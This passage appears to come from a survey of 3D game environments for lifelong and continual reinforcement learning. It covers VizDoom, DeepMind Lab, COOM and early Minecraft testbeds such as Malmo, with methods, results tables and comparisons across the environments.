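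After a million learning steps and 29 hours, the agent's average score was about 1,300. It sometimes got a perfect score, but from some starting positions it did no better than random play. It walked towards medikits and backed out of dead ends, but often turned left and right on the spot. Its only memory was the last four observations, about a second of play, so it could not remember a medikit two corners back.

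### DeepMind Lab

*DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016) is built on the engine that Kempka and colleagues had rejected, partly because it lacked scripting. Beattie and colleagues added a level-building interface in the programming language Lua. A researcher can draw a maze as a plain text file, with one character for walls and others for doors and starting points, then use Lua to define rewards, items, opponents and restarts.

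The agent sees a colour image and can optionally receive depth and its own velocity. It can move in four directions, look around, jump, crouch and fire a tagging device, and can combine several of these actions in one step. The game waits for each action, as in VizDoom's synchronous mode.

The original levels fall into four families, and the navigation levels with a fixed map come in two versions.

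| Levels | What stays the same | What changes between episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit gathering: collect apples and melons, avoid lemons | Map | – |
| Fixed maze, fixed goal | Maze and goal | Starting point |
| Fixed maze, random goal | Maze | Starting point and goal |
| Random maze | Rules only | The whole maze |
| Laser tag: hit computer-controlled opponents | Arena | In some levels, the opponents' colours and textures |

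The fixed and random mazes test different kinds of memory. In a fixed maze, the agent can store the layout in its weights over thousands of episodes. In a random maze, the weights can hold only a general way of exploring, so the agent has to learn the new layout within a three-minute episode and use it to reach the goal repeatedly. A good score in the fixed maze is therefore weak evidence of how well the agent will do in a random one, as with fixed and random seeds in Minecraft.

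### One agent for thirty levels

In *IMPALA*, Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) introduced DMLab-30, a set of thirty DeepMind Lab levels. The levels include mazes, laser tag, memory tests, outdoor terrain and tasks with written instructions. The researchers used them to test whether one network could learn all thirty at once, and whether it would do better or worse than thirty separate networks.

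IMPALA is a training system designed to handle that much experience. Many copies of the agent play in parallel and send their experience to a central learner, which updates the network. By the time the experience arrives, the learner's policy has often changed, so IMPALA applies a correction called V-trace. Part of it is a weight for each step:

$$\rho = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\pi(a|x)}{\mu(a|x)}\right)$$

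Here $\mu$ is the older policy that chose action $a$ in state $x$, and $\pi$ is the current policy. If $\mu$ chose the action with probability 0.6 and $\pi$ would choose it with probability 0.3, the weight is 0.5 and the step has half the influence on the update. The network also contained an LSTM, a component that carries information from one step to the next, so the agent could use information about things no longer in view.

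Espeholt and colleagues normalised scores to human play and capped the score for each level at 100 per cent, so that superhuman scores on a few levels could not offset failures on others.

| Agent | Average score on DMLab-30 |
|---|---|
| One agent, older training system (A3C) | 23.8% |
| Thirty separate IMPALA agents | 44.5% |
| One IMPALA agent | 46.5% |
| One IMPALA agent, settings adjusted during training | 49.4% |

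Espeholt and colleagues concluded that training on some levels helped the agent on others, and found gains in the language and laser-tag tasks. The fairest comparison is between the specialists' 44.5 per cent and the single agent's 46.5 per cent, because the last agent also benefited from a better way of choosing its training settings. That gap is small, especially as each figure comes from the best run. Still, the single agent at least matched thirty specialists without being told which level it was playing.

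On Atari, the same system did much worse when one network was trained on all 57 games, averaging 177 per cent of the human score, compared with 958 per cent when a separate network was trained for each game. A few games with enormous scores inflate these uncapped averages, but the contrast with DeepMind Lab makes sense because its levels share controls, a viewpoint and a visual style, while Atari games share little.

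Both results concern multi-task learning, not lifelong learning.

### CLEAR: replaying old experience

Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, tested for forgetting directly. They used three DeepMind Lab levels, in which the agent explored to find objects, collected objects in rooms, or solved a puzzle with keys and doors. They trained a separate network on each level, one network on all three levels at once, and one network on one level at a time in a repeating cycle. The total amount of experience on each level was the same under all three schedules.

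This design separates forgetting from interference, in which two tasks need incompatible behaviour. Interference would have made the network trained on all three levels at once do worse than the separate networks, but it did slightly better. The network trained on the levels one after another did far worse, and its score on a level fell as soon as training moved to another, so the cause was forgetting.

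Their remedy, CLEAR, trains on a mixture of new and stored experience, half of each in most runs. It uses V-trace to correct for the age of the stored experience. It also penalises the network for departing from its earlier behaviour in stored situations:

$$L = \sum_a \mu(a|h)\,\log\frac{\mu(a|h)}{\pi(a|h)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the stored policy, $\pi$ is the current one and $h$ is the network's internal state. Suppose the agent used to turn left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. The penalty is about 0.04 if it now turns left with probability 0.8, and about 0.37 if that probability has fallen to 0.5. A similar term keeps the agent's estimates of future reward close to the old ones.

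The scores below are averages over the whole of training, including the periods when the agent was practising another level.

| Training | Finding objects | Collecting in rooms | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| One network, all levels at once | 32.4 | 8.8 | 20.6 |
| One network, levels in turn | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| Levels in turn, with CLEAR | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
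| CLEAR without the penalties | 28.7 | 7.8 | 16.6 |
| CLEAR with stored experience only | 31.1 | 7.5 | 13.4 |

CLEAR recovered most of the performance lost to forgetting, and most of that gain came from replay alone. Unlike elastic weight consolidation, it didn't require information about when the level changed, and it outperformed that method in a separate comparison on Atari. In a run of 900 million frames, storing a random sample of 5 million worked almost as well as storing 450 million, with slightly more forgetting.

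Rolnick and colleagues also inserted a fourth level at different points in the cycle to check whether a growing store of old experience slowed new learning. With CLEAR, the agent learned the new level equally well whenever it was introduced. When the agent learned from stored experience alone, it did worse if the level was introduced later, because the new level then made up a smaller share of the store.

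In the same test, the agent did no better on the new level after training on more earlier levels, so there is no sign of increasing transfer. CLEAR looks like a good way to keep skills, but this experiment doesn't show that it helps an agent build on them. Its penalty for abandoning old behaviour could also hold the agent back, for example if the available actions changed.

### COOM: eight tasks in Doom

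Early work on lifelong learning in VizDoom mostly changed how the world looked. Lomonaco, Desai and colleagues (2020) presented CRLMaze in *Continual Reinforcement Learning in 3D Non-Stationary Environments*. The agent's goal is always to pick up objects, while the lighting, textures and objects change. LevDoom, a VizDoom add-on listed on the Farama Foundation's *Third-party environments* page, has four scenarios at five levels of difficulty.

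*COOM* (Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, 2023) changes the goal as well across its eight scenarios, so a habit that works in one task can be harmful in the next. In Run and Gun the agent hunts monsters, and in Hide and Seek it runs from them. In Floor is Lava it should stay on safe platforms, while in Raise the Roof it must keep moving to find switches that stop the ceiling from crushing it.

The agent trained on each scenario for 200,000 steps, always in the same order. A success score of 0 meant random play, and 1 meant the performance of an agent trained on that scenario alone until it stopped improving. The researchers ran each method ten times and measured forgetting and forward transfer much as Wołczyk and colleagues had done with the robot arm. The table shows six of the methods, and its last column comes from a harder version of the same eight tasks.

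| Method | Average performance | Forgetting | Forward transfer | Average performance, hard version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClonEx-SAC: imitate old behaviour on stored samples | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| PackNet: freeze weights for old tasks | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| L2: penalise all changes to weights equally | 0.71 | −0.04 | −0.32 | 0.10 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.65 | 0.05 | −0.38 | 0.07 |
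| Fine-tuning: protect nothing | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| A-GEM: alter updates that conflict with stored samples | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

Some methods again did well on only one of forgetting and transfer. Elastic weight consolidation kept old skills but learned new tasks more slowly than an agent starting from scratch, as it had with the robot arm. Fine-tuning and A-GEM forgot old skills but learned new tasks faster than an agent starting from scratch. PackNet and ClonEx-SAC, which works much like CLEAR, did well on both. Tomilin and colleagues attribute the transfer mainly to navigation, since agents need to avoid walls in nearly every scenario.

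The transfer scores are less reliable than they look. When agents learned only the last four tasks, forward transfer was negative for seven of nine methods, including ClonEx-SAC (−0.26) and PackNet (−0.24). Each score averages just three tasks, because the first has nothing before it, so one bad pairing can lower it. Tomilin and colleagues also compared performance on those four tasks with and without training on the other four first. Averaged over six methods, the earlier training raised performance only from 0.62 to 0.64. In a separate sequence that kept the hunting goal and changed the appearance, performance rose from 0.60 to 0.67.

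In the hard version, monsters take more hits, the agent moves more slowly in some scenarios and useful items are scarcer. No method performed well. Elastic weight consolidation had a forgetting score of 0.00, but only because it had learned little that it could forget, with an average performance of 0.07.

COOM also helped its agents by telling them which task they were playing and giving the network a separate output layer for each task. With a single shared output layer, PackNet fell from 0.84 to 0.68 and fine-tuning from 0.44 to 0.13. The separate layers may also explain why the basic agent could still reach its old peak scores after ten rounds of the same tasks, unlike the Atari agents of Abbas and colleagues.

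Memory within an episode played little part in these results. The agents saw only the last four frames, and adding an LSTM reduced ClonEx-SAC's score from 0.89 to 0.02, although PackNet still worked with one. While COOM is a good test of whether an agent remembers earlier tasks, it is a weak test of whether the agent remembers parts of the environment that are out of view.

### Speed, resets and simple objects

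The best argument for these engines is that experiments need little enough computing that researchers can repeat them and change one thing at a time. Most methods tested on COOM finished a four-task sequence in 16 or 17 hours on a computer with two consumer graphics cards. *DSLE* (2026), which turns boss fights from the game Dark Souls into a learning environment, also notes that VizDoom and similar environments make results reproducible by giving researchers direct access to states, rewards and resets.

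Recent projects keep the first-person format but replace the old engines. *JAXenstein* (2026) rebuilds light versions of VizDoom and DeepMind Lab tasks with a faster renderer modelled on Wolfenstein 3D, a shooter older than Doom. *A Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Navigation Tasks* (2025) uses mazes made in the Godot engine and about 3,000 recorded episodes of human play. It measures transfer, forgetting and the resources used in training, but its agents learn from the recordings instead of exploring for themselves.

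Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, argue that a lifelong learner should learn over one uninterrupted lifetime, without resets or any signal that the task has changed. A reset can refill an exhausted supply or rescue the agent from a bad position, so the agent doesn't have to deal with the lasting effects of its actions. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, likewise count episodic benchmarks among the standard practices that hinder continual learning.

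The objection applies well to these engines. VizDoom's health-gathering episodes last a minute at most, and DeepMind Lab's random mazes last three minutes. An agent that wastes medikits gets a fresh supply in the next episode. But resets are the easiest way to compare experienced and new agents fairly. A benchmark can keep resets for its tests and still let the agent train for much longer between tests.

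Another problem is that the worlds are simple. Khetarpal and colleagues found the layout, appearance and objects of both environments unnatural, and *Unity* (2018) criticised DeepMind Lab's decades-old graphics and physics. For lifelong learning, the objects matter more than the graphics. An apple in DeepMind Lab gives points and a medikit in Doom restores health, but the agent can't use either to make anything else. COOM's Arms Dealer scenario has a dependency chain of two steps, in which the agent picks up a weapon and delivers it to a platform. Researchers could script longer chains in either engine, but they would have to invent every recipe, whereas Minecraft comes with hundreds.

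## The first Minecraft testbeds, 2015 to 2018

Between 2015 and 2018, researchers mostly used Minecraft to build small rooms and mazes out of blocks and test learning agents inside them. These first experiments made almost no use of the game's crafting recipes.

### BurlapCraft and planning

Some of the earliest work came from roboticists at Brown University who wanted a substitute for real robots. In *Minecraft as an Experimental World for AI in Robotics*, Aluru, Tellex and colleagues (2015) pointed out that experiments with robots are slow and expensive, while a researcher can build a test room in Minecraft quickly. The game had over 100 million registered users, so it would be easy to find people who already knew the controls and could demonstrate a task. The researchers also considered its range of tasks wider than that of the Arcade Learning Environment, since Minecraft is rich enough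 for players to build computers inside it.

A 2012 project had already used text from a Minecraft wiki to make plans, but in a simplified model instead of the game itself. BurlapCraft, Aluru and colleagues' modification, connects the running game to a library of planning and learning algorithms. Unlike most reinforcement learning agents, a planner starts with a model of what each action does and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. BurlapCraft gives the planner a list of the objects in the world, such as blocks and rooms, with their positions. The agent has eight actions for moving, turning, looking, changing the item in its hand, and destroying or placing a block. Aluru and colleagues left crafting and smelting for later.

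They built five test areas, none larger than 14 by 14 blocks. Two of these were mazes with the same layout and a gold block as the goal, but in the harder maze six removable blocks stood in the way. Two standard search algorithms solved the easier maze in under a millisecond and ran out of memory on the harder one. The agent could pick up the six blocks and put them down on any of the maze's 90 open squares, and the number of possible arrangements is

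$$\binom{90}{6} = 622{,}614{,}630$$

Nearly all of those arrangements are irrelevant to reaching the gold. Abel, Hershkowitz and colleagues (2015), in *Goal-Based Action Priors*, taught a planner to ignore actions that were unlikely to help:

1. They generated 100 small worlds, 20 for each of five goals, such as smelting gold or getting past a wall. Each had at most 10,000 states, few enough to solve exactly.
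2. They counted how often each action was the best one under particular conditions, for example when the goal was to smelt gold and the agent was looking at gold ore.
3. In new worlds with 50,000 to a million states, the planner used these counts to estimate the probability that each action was best. It dropped any action whose probability fell below 0.2 divided by the number of actions, which is about 2 per cent for nine actions.

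The table gives averages over 100 new worlds. A plan loses one point per step and ten for stepping into lava. An update is one recalculation of a state's estimated value.

| Planner | Cost of plan | Updates | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior knowledge | 36.4 | 34,694 | 242 s |
| Conditions written by an expert | 22.7 | 24,804 | 166 s |
| Conditions learned in small worlds | 10.6 | 14,288 | 93 s |

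This does test transfer, because the same planner faced the same kinds of new world with and without earlier experience. Learning reduced the number of updates for all five goals but produced lower-cost plans for only two. In the mining task, the average cost rose from 6.5 to 12.7 because the planner sometimes discarded the destroy action when it was needed. Abel and colleagues also gave the planner a model of the game and 51 features for the conditions, and they kept the learned values fixed during the test.

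### Project Malmo

BurlapCraft suited planners that read the game state directly. *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation* (Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues, 2016) presented Project Malmo as a platform for AI research in general, with tasks ranging from navigation and survival to collaboration. Microsoft first shared it with a small group of computer scientists, then opened it to everyone in July 2016 (Linn, *Researchers use Minecraft for AI research*, 2016). MineRL, a later environment for Minecraft competitions, is built on Malmo (MineRL, *Environment Handlers*).

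Malmo modifies the game client, the program a player runs, so that another program can play instead. That program sends commands to the game and receives observations and rewards. Malmo calls each task a mission. Microsoft's *How does the platform work?* explains that a mission describes the world, what the agent observes, what earns a reward and what ends the task. Researchers usually write missions in XML, a text format that labels each piece of information with a named tag. Microsoft's *XML Schema Documentation* lists the options, some of which are below.

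| Part of a mission | Options |
|---|---|
| World | Flat ground, a saved world or ordinary generated terrain; added blocks and items; weather and time of day |
| Observations | Video, names of surrounding blocks, nearby creatures, inventory, chat messages |
| Actions | Continuous movement, steps of one block, inventory commands, simple crafting, chat |
| Rewards | Touching a type of block, collecting an item, reaching a position, copying a structure |
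| End of mission | Time limit, or reaching a certain position, block or item |

A mission can include several agents. Each agent has its own client, observations, actions and rewards, and all the clients connect to one server that stores the shared world.

A cliff-walking mission from Microsoft's *Malmo Platform Tutorial* shows how the parts fit together:

1. The XML file defines a course with lava and a blue goal block, and lets the agent move one block at a time.
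2. The same file sets the rewards: 100 points for touching the blue block, −100 for touching lava and −1 for every command.
3. A short Python script loads the file and adds more lava. Each of 36 floor squares has a one in ten chance of becoming lava.
4. Malmo sends the mission to Minecraft, which prepares the world and puts the agent at the start.
5. The agent sends a move, the game carries it out, and Malmo returns the reward and a new observation.
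6. The mission ends when the agent touches lava or the blue block, and the script starts it again.

An agent that reaches the goal in 14 moves earns 100 − 14 = 86 points. One that walks into lava on its third move earns −103.

The tutorial's agent keeps a table with a value for every move from every square, and nearly always picks the move with the highest value. If it simply records the last reward for each move, it soon learns to avoid lava. But most other moves earn −1 whether or not they lead towards the goal, so the agent also has to count what comes next:

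$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of move $a$ from square $s$, $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next square, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 1$, the last move before the goal is worth 99, the move before it 98, and so on back to the start. A deep Q-network estimates $Q(s,a)$ with a neural network instead of a table.

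Malmo's default of reusing worlds can interfere with measurements of transfer. Creating a world is slow, so Malmo reuses the old one where it can, which means that changes made in one mission, such as a tunnel, may still be there in the next. Microsoft's *XML Schema Documentation* lists an option to force a world reset, but it is off by default.

### Mazes that require memory

Oh, Chockalingam and colleagues (2016), in *Control of Memory, Active Perception, and Action in Minecraft*, tested whether agents could remember what they had seen and use it on maps they had never visited. The agent received small images of 32 by 32 pixels. It could turn left or right, look up or down, and step forward or back. There were three kinds of map:

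- In the I-maze, a coloured block at one end of a corridor shows which of two goals at the other end is correct. Yellow means the red goal and green means the blue one.
- In the pattern-matching map, the agent looks into two rooms and goes to the blue block if their colour patterns are the same, or the red block if they differ.
- In the random mazes, the agent searches for one or two goals among randomly placed walls. In some versions, a coloured block indicates which goal to visit or in what order.

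Oh and colleagues compared five networks. One was the deep Q-network (DQN), which sees the last few frames together. Another, DRQN, adds an LSTM. The other three, which were new, store recent frames and look up the ones that matter for the current decision. Each stored frame $i$ has a list of numbers $k_i$, called a key, and the network produces a query $h$ of the same length. The weight on each frame depends on how well its key matches the query:

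$$p_i = \frac{\exp(h \cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(h \cdot k_j)}$$

Suppose the memory holds 11 frames, as it did in training on the I-maze. If the frame with the coloured block has a match of 3 and the other ten have a match of 0, that frame gets a weight of 0.67 and each of the others gets 0.03, so the network retrieves mostly the colour.

The three new networks differ in how they form the query. MQN uses only the current frame, RMQN adds an LSTM, and FRMQN also uses what it retrieved at the previous step. The table gives success rates in per cent. The last two columns show the random mazes, the hardest version, which have two goals whose order depends on the coloured block.

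| Network | I-maze, 9 blocks long (trained) | I-maze, 40 blocks long (new) | Patterns (trained) | Patterns (new) | Random mazes (trained) | Random mazes (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 99.0 | 46.6 | 62.9 | 60.1 | 68.0 | 54.5 |
| DRQN | 98.4 | 59.2 | 49.7 | 49.2 | 78.5 | 48.8 |
| MQN | 98.0 | 77.2 | 99.0 | 69.3 | 67.7 | 47.3 |
| RMQN | 94.6 | 71.3 | 82.5 | 62.3 | 83.7 | 62.4 |
| FRMQN | 100.0 | 89.0 | 100.0 | 91.8 | 87.4 | 63.8 |

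In the I-maze's long corridor, DQN did no better than guessing, which is right half the time. Its input held only the last 12 frames, and by the end of the corridor the coloured block was no longer among them. FRMQN retrieved the frame showing the block when it reached the end and had to choose. MQN learned the training patterns almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones, which suggests that it had memorised the training patterns.

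All five networks did worse in new random mazes than in familiar ones. In larger mazes, FRMQN's success rate fell to 51.5 per cent, even with twice as many steps allowed. With longer training, scores on new maps eventually stopped improving, although scores on the training maps were still rising.

The scores on new maps are probably too high, because Oh and colleagues used those same maps to pick the ten best versions of each network from every training run. They did this for all five networks, so the networks' ranking is more trustworthy than their scores. The experiment also tested each kind of task separately, so its results are not evidence of transfer between tasks, and neither is success on an unseen world seed.

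### Reusable skills

Tessler, Givony and colleagues (2016), in *A Deep Hierarchical Approach to Lifelong Learning in Minecraft*, tested the reuse of skills across tasks. They first trained separate deep Q-networks on small tasks in single rooms: finding the exit (in two rooms), picking up a block, breaking a block and placing a block. The agent saw the last four frames and could move forward, turn, break, pick up or place. After some tuning, each skill network succeeded in nearly every 30-step episode.

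They then trained another network, the controller, to choose between single actions and whole skills. A single action lasts one step. If the controller picks a skill, that skill's network plays until it finishes and then hands control back. The controller learns towards this target:

$$y_t = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^j r_{t+j} + \gamma^k \max_{\sigma'} Q(s_{t+k},\sigma')$$

Here $k$ is the number of steps the chosen action or skill lasted, and $\sigma'$ ranges over all the actions and skills available afterwards. With $k = 1$, this is the rule from the cliff-walking example. If a skill takes 20 steps to reach an exit, one update carries the exit's value back 20 steps instead of one, so the controller can learn a long route from far fewer choices.

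The simpler test had two connected rooms. The first room's exit looked different from the one in training, but the second room's goal looked the same. The controller could use the movement actions and one navigation skill.

| Agent in the two-room test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard deep Q-network, trained for 39 epochs | 50% |
| Navigation skill alone, no further training | 67.7% |
| Controller with the skill, after one epoch | 73.1% |
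| Controller with the skill, after 39 epochs | 76% |

The navigation skill had never been trained in the two rooms, yet it beat a network that had, which is good evidence of transfer. Training the controller added only about eight points. Some of the controller's early advantage could also come from having an action that lasts many steps, regardless of what the skill had learned. Rusu and colleagues had used a frozen random network to separate such effects in Atari, but Tessler and colleagues reported no similar control experiment.

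The harder test had three rooms. The agent had to get around obstacles in the first, collect a block and break a door in the second, and place the block in the third. It received a small penalty at every step and its only positive reward at the end. The controller had four skills, one for each task.

Keeping a separate network for every skill takes more and more memory, so Tessler and colleagues also tried distillation, in which one "student" network learns to imitate several "teachers". The student had a separate output layer for each skill and shared everything else. For each situation $s$, training reduced the difference between the student's values $Q_S$ and a rescaled version of the teacher's values $Q_T$:

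$$\text{cost}(s) = \left\| \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_T(s)}{\tau}\right) - Q_S(s) \right\|^2$$

The softmax turns the teacher's values into positive numbers that add up to 1, and a lower temperature $\tau$ gives the best action a larger share. If the teacher's values for two actions are 1.0 and 0.9, the student's targets are 0.52 and 0.48 with $\tau = 1$, but 0.73 and 0.27 with $\tau = 0.1$. The lower temperature gave better results.

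| Skill | Separate networks | One distilled network, τ = 0.1 | One distilled network, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 94.6% | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| Picking up | 100% | 99.6% | 83.3% |
| Breaking | 100% | 78.5% | 73.0% |
| Placing | 100% | 78.5% | 73.0% |

In the three-room test, the controller succeeded 85 per cent of the time with separate skill networks. This rose to 91 per cent when it trained with double DQN, a variant less prone to overestimating rewards, and to 94 per cent with double DQN and the distilled skills. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the last two are too close to tell apart. Double DQN without skills never solved the task.

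The weaker skills did no harm, even though an agent with one try at each job using the distilled skills would complete all four in only about half its attempts (0.815 × 0.996 × 0.785 × 0.785). The controller presumably made up for their failures with repeated tries and single actions. By the end of training, it used skills only about 20 per cent of the time.

The double DQN baseline failed without extra rewards, but it solved the three rooms when Tessler and colleagues added rewards generated by the agent itself. It needed much more training to do so, and they left out the figures. The skills therefore made learning faster on a task that was possible without them.

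### How far this was lifelong learning

Tessler and colleagues said their system had all the basic building blocks of lifelong learning, but acknowledged that it was not an end-to-end solution. They had evidence for transfer. Their evidence for retention was weaker because the student learned from all four teachers during the same training process, which is closer to multi-task learning. Testing for forgetting would have required adding a fifth skill later and then retesting the first four.

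The researchers also decided in advance which skills the agent would need. They built a training room for each skill and trained all four before the controller started on the three rooms, which required exactly those skills. An agent that starts in an ordinary Minecraft world has to find out which skills are worth learning. Tessler and colleagues planned to let the agent learn and refine skills while solving a task. Voyager, a later agent based on a language model, does something somewhat similar when it adds to its skill library during play.

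*Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017), a survey, describes their result as transfer between simple tasks, which seems accurate. It also covers Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning, in which a teacher program chooses what the agent practises next. The program favours tasks on which the agent is improving or getting worse, so a skill that starts to fade gets more practice. An agent trained this way solved mazes that it could not learn when it practised the subtasks equally often. The system addresses forgetting more directly than distillation does, although a designer still has to provide the list of tasks.

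### An open world reduced to rooms

Researchers mostly justified choosing Minecraft by citing parts of the game that they left out of their experiments. Brown CS News (2015) quoted Stefanie Tellex, who worked on both Brown projects: "If you can do all of Minecraft you could solve anything." Oh and colleagues introduced the game as a place to collect resources, build structures and survive attacks, but their agents could only walk and look around. Tessler and colleagues illustrated the reuse of skills with an agent that builds a wooden house by chopping trees, sanding the wood and nailing boards together. Minecraft has no sanding or nails, and the agent they trained couldn't craft anything.

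A few of the tasks had short dependency chains. In Abel and colleagues' smelting task, the agent had to mine gold before putting it in the furnace. In the three-room task, the agent had to use the block from the second room in the third room. These chains are much shorter than the twelve steps needed to get a diamond.

Researchers had good practical reasons to keep the rooms small. Six movable blocks were too many for BurlapCraft's search algorithms. Learning agents were slowed by the game itself, which Tessler and colleagues measured at about 0.4 seconds per step. That is far slower than VizDoom, and a million steps would take more than four and a half days. To get more out of each step, they trained the network 16 times between one game state and the next.

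Researchers could have run most of these experiments in VizDoom or DeepMind Lab, except for the tasks that involved breaking and placing blocks. Tessler and colleagues named Doom as another place to use their method. The full Minecraft world was readily available, at least in Malmo, where the last step of Microsoft's tutorial changes one line to replace flat ground with ordinary terrain. But ordinary terrain would have had no walls to keep the agent near its goal, and an agent that explored at random would have had little chance of finding a reward.

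## The five environments compared feature by feature

Minecraft has the largest world and the longest dependency chains of the five environments, but it runs slowly. The speeds in the table below come from two separate tests. *Megaverse* (Petrenko, Wijmans and colleagues, 2021) tested Atari, VizDoom and DeepMind Lab on one machine, with copies of each running in parallel. *Craftium* (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2024) tested single copies of VizDoom and of MineDojo, a platform for Minecraft research. The number of Minecraft tasks comes from the *MineDojo* paper (2022).

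| | CartPole | ALE (Atari) | VizDoom | DeepMind Lab | Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Four numbers | Screen image | First-person image | First-person image | First-person image, or blocks and inventory as data |
| Action set | Push left or right | 18 joystick and button combinations | Buttons chosen for each scenario | Move, look, jump, crouch and tag, in combination | Keyboard and mouse, or a short list of commands |
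| World size and generation | Track 4.8 units long | Fixed levels | Maps drawn by researchers | Maps drawn by researchers, or random mazes | Practically endless terrain, generated from a seed |
| Do changes to the world last? | Nothing to change | Until the level or game ends | Until the episode ends | Until the episode ends | Until someone resets the world |
| Dependency chains | None | Short, such as a key before a door | Two steps in COOM | Short, such as a key before a door | Twelve steps to a diamond |
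| Number and source of tasks | One, from control research | About 55 in most studies, from commercial games | Eight in COOM, written by researchers | Thirty in DMLab-30, written by researchers | Over 3,000 in MineDojo, built on the game's own rules |
| Randomness | Starting values | None originally; sticky actions add some | Placement of monsters and items | Starting points, goals and some mazes | Terrain (unless the seed is fixed) and creatures |
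| Access to the true state | Complete | The console's 128 bytes of memory | Depth, health, ammunition | Depth, velocity | Depends on the platform; Malmo gives nearby blocks and inventory |
| Observations per second, parallel copies (Petrenko and colleagues; 12 CPUs, RTX 3090 graphics card) | Not tested | 19,400 | 38,100 | 6,100 | Not tested |
| Steps per second, one copy (Malagón and colleagues; Xeon Silver 4309Y, A5000 graphics card) | Not tested | Not tested | 2,092 | Not tested | 72 |

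### What the speeds mean

The two rows of speeds can't be combined, because the tests differed in the number of copies, the size of the images and the way they counted skipped frames. VizDoom, which is in both rows, has a speed of 38,100 in one and 2,092 in the other. Image size alone has a large effect. *ViZDoom Competitions* (2018) reports up to 2,500 frames per second at 320 by 240 pixels, and 7,000 at 160 by 120.

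In the last row, VizDoom is 29 times as fast as Minecraft. The gap would probably be larger at equal resolution, since VizDoom was drawing images with about 19 times as many pixels. Malagón and colleagues give several reasons for Minecraft's slowness. It is written in Java, which is slower than the C++ used in their own engine. Its code is closed, so researchers can't remove the parts that a task doesn't need. It is also designed to run with a monitor, so the research platforms have to simulate one in software. *Craftax* (2024) measured only 133 steps per second from MineRL with eight copies running, and says even this is probably an overestimate because the test used random actions and no learning.

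The amount of play in a step also varies. *Polycraft World AI Lab (PAL)* (Goss, Steininger and colleagues, 2023) describes a Minecraft platform on which an agent can break a block with one command, whereas breaking a log through a pixel interface takes about 60 attacks. PAL ran at about 73 ticks per second when the agent requested a PNG screen image every time, about 300 with JPEG images and about 550 with no images. An agent that reads the game state as data can therefore get through far more of the game in an hour, but it does not learn to see or aim.

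### "Discrete" is the wrong contrast

Goss and colleagues contrast the "discrete, closed" environments of CartPole and ALE (Atari) with virtual 3D worlds. If "discrete" means having separate steps or values, the five environments don't divide this way. CartPole has only two actions, but its positions, angles and velocities are continuous. Atari has 18 separate actions, but the agent usually works from a screen image, as it does in VizDoom.

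Minecraft also mixes discrete and continuous features. Szlam, Gray and colleagues (2019) point out in *Why Build an Assistant in Minecraft?* that its blocks sit on a coarse grid, while players and creatures can stand anywhere between the grid lines. Mouse movement is continuous, but many researchers replace it with a few fixed turns. The agents built by Oh and colleagues and by Tessler and colleagues chose from short lists of actions, and PAL's movement command moves the agent one block at a time.

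The tasks in CartPole and Atari are closed, meaning that the designer has fixed the goal and nearly everything that can happen on the way to it. A Minecraft player can pursue goals that no researcher listed.

### What two tasks can share

An agent can transfer learning only between tasks that have something in common. The examples below show what it could reuse between two Atari games, two Doom scenarios and two Minecraft tools.

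| First task, then second | What the agent can reuse | What it still has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, then Freeway | Picking out moving objects | New objects and controls, and avoiding objects instead of hitting them |
| Run and Gun, then Hide and Seek (COOM) | Controls, avoiding walls, recognising monsters | Running from monsters instead of hunting them |
| Wooden pickaxe, then stone pickaxe | Getting logs; making planks, sticks, a crafting table and the wooden pickaxe | Mining stone, and using it in the recipe in place of planks |

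The Atari games share very little, and some of what the agent learned about moving objects in one game may hurt its performance in another. In the Doom scenarios, the agent has the same body and the buildings have the same style, which fits Tomilin and colleagues' finding that transfer in COOM came mainly from navigation. In Minecraft, the whole first task is part of the second. An agent starting with nothing needs seven items to finish the stone pickaxe, and it already learned to get the first five in the first task.

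Already knowing how to do some of a task's steps can decide whether an agent ever finds a reward. For illustration, if a task has seven steps and an untrained agent has a one in ten chance of completing each by luck, its chance of completing all seven is one in ten million. An agent that can reliably do the first five needs luck only for the last two, so its chance is one in a hundred.

Minecraft's thousands of tasks recombine the same parts. Szlam and colleagues attribute this shared structure to a few hundred kinds of block, a small list of crafting recipes and very simple physics.

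The two pickaxes are an unusually easy case, since the agent can repeat its old behaviour and add new steps at the end. Making a wooden pickaxe and then a wooden axe would be a better test of flexible reuse, because both take three planks and two sticks, in different patterns, and neither is a step towards the other. In either case, the shared parts make transfer possible but don't guarantee it. An agent could still overwrite what it knew about logs, or fail to recognise that the second task needs them.

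### Lasting changes and generated worlds

Lasting changes make it harder to combine skills, because one skill can remove the conditions another needs. In PAL's POGO task, for example, the agent has to make a pogo stick in an arena with five trees. It cuts down trees for wood, makes a tap out of the wood, and fixes the tap to a standing tree to collect rubber. An agent that learned to gather wood in a separate task might cut down all five trees and have none left to tap. It would fail only near the end of the task, so it would have to connect that failure with something it did near the beginning.

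Actions in the older environments can have delayed effects too, such as a broken brick in Breakout, but the next level or episode soon undoes them. In Minecraft, a hole, a bridge or a chest of supplies can outlast the task in which the agent made it. Researchers can therefore study how agents prepare for later tasks, though they still need to reset the world to measure skill transfer.

Generated terrain matters for transfer because it keeps an agent from relying on a memorised route. DeepMind Lab's random mazes do this just as well, but Minecraft also has crafting rules that stay the same from map to map.

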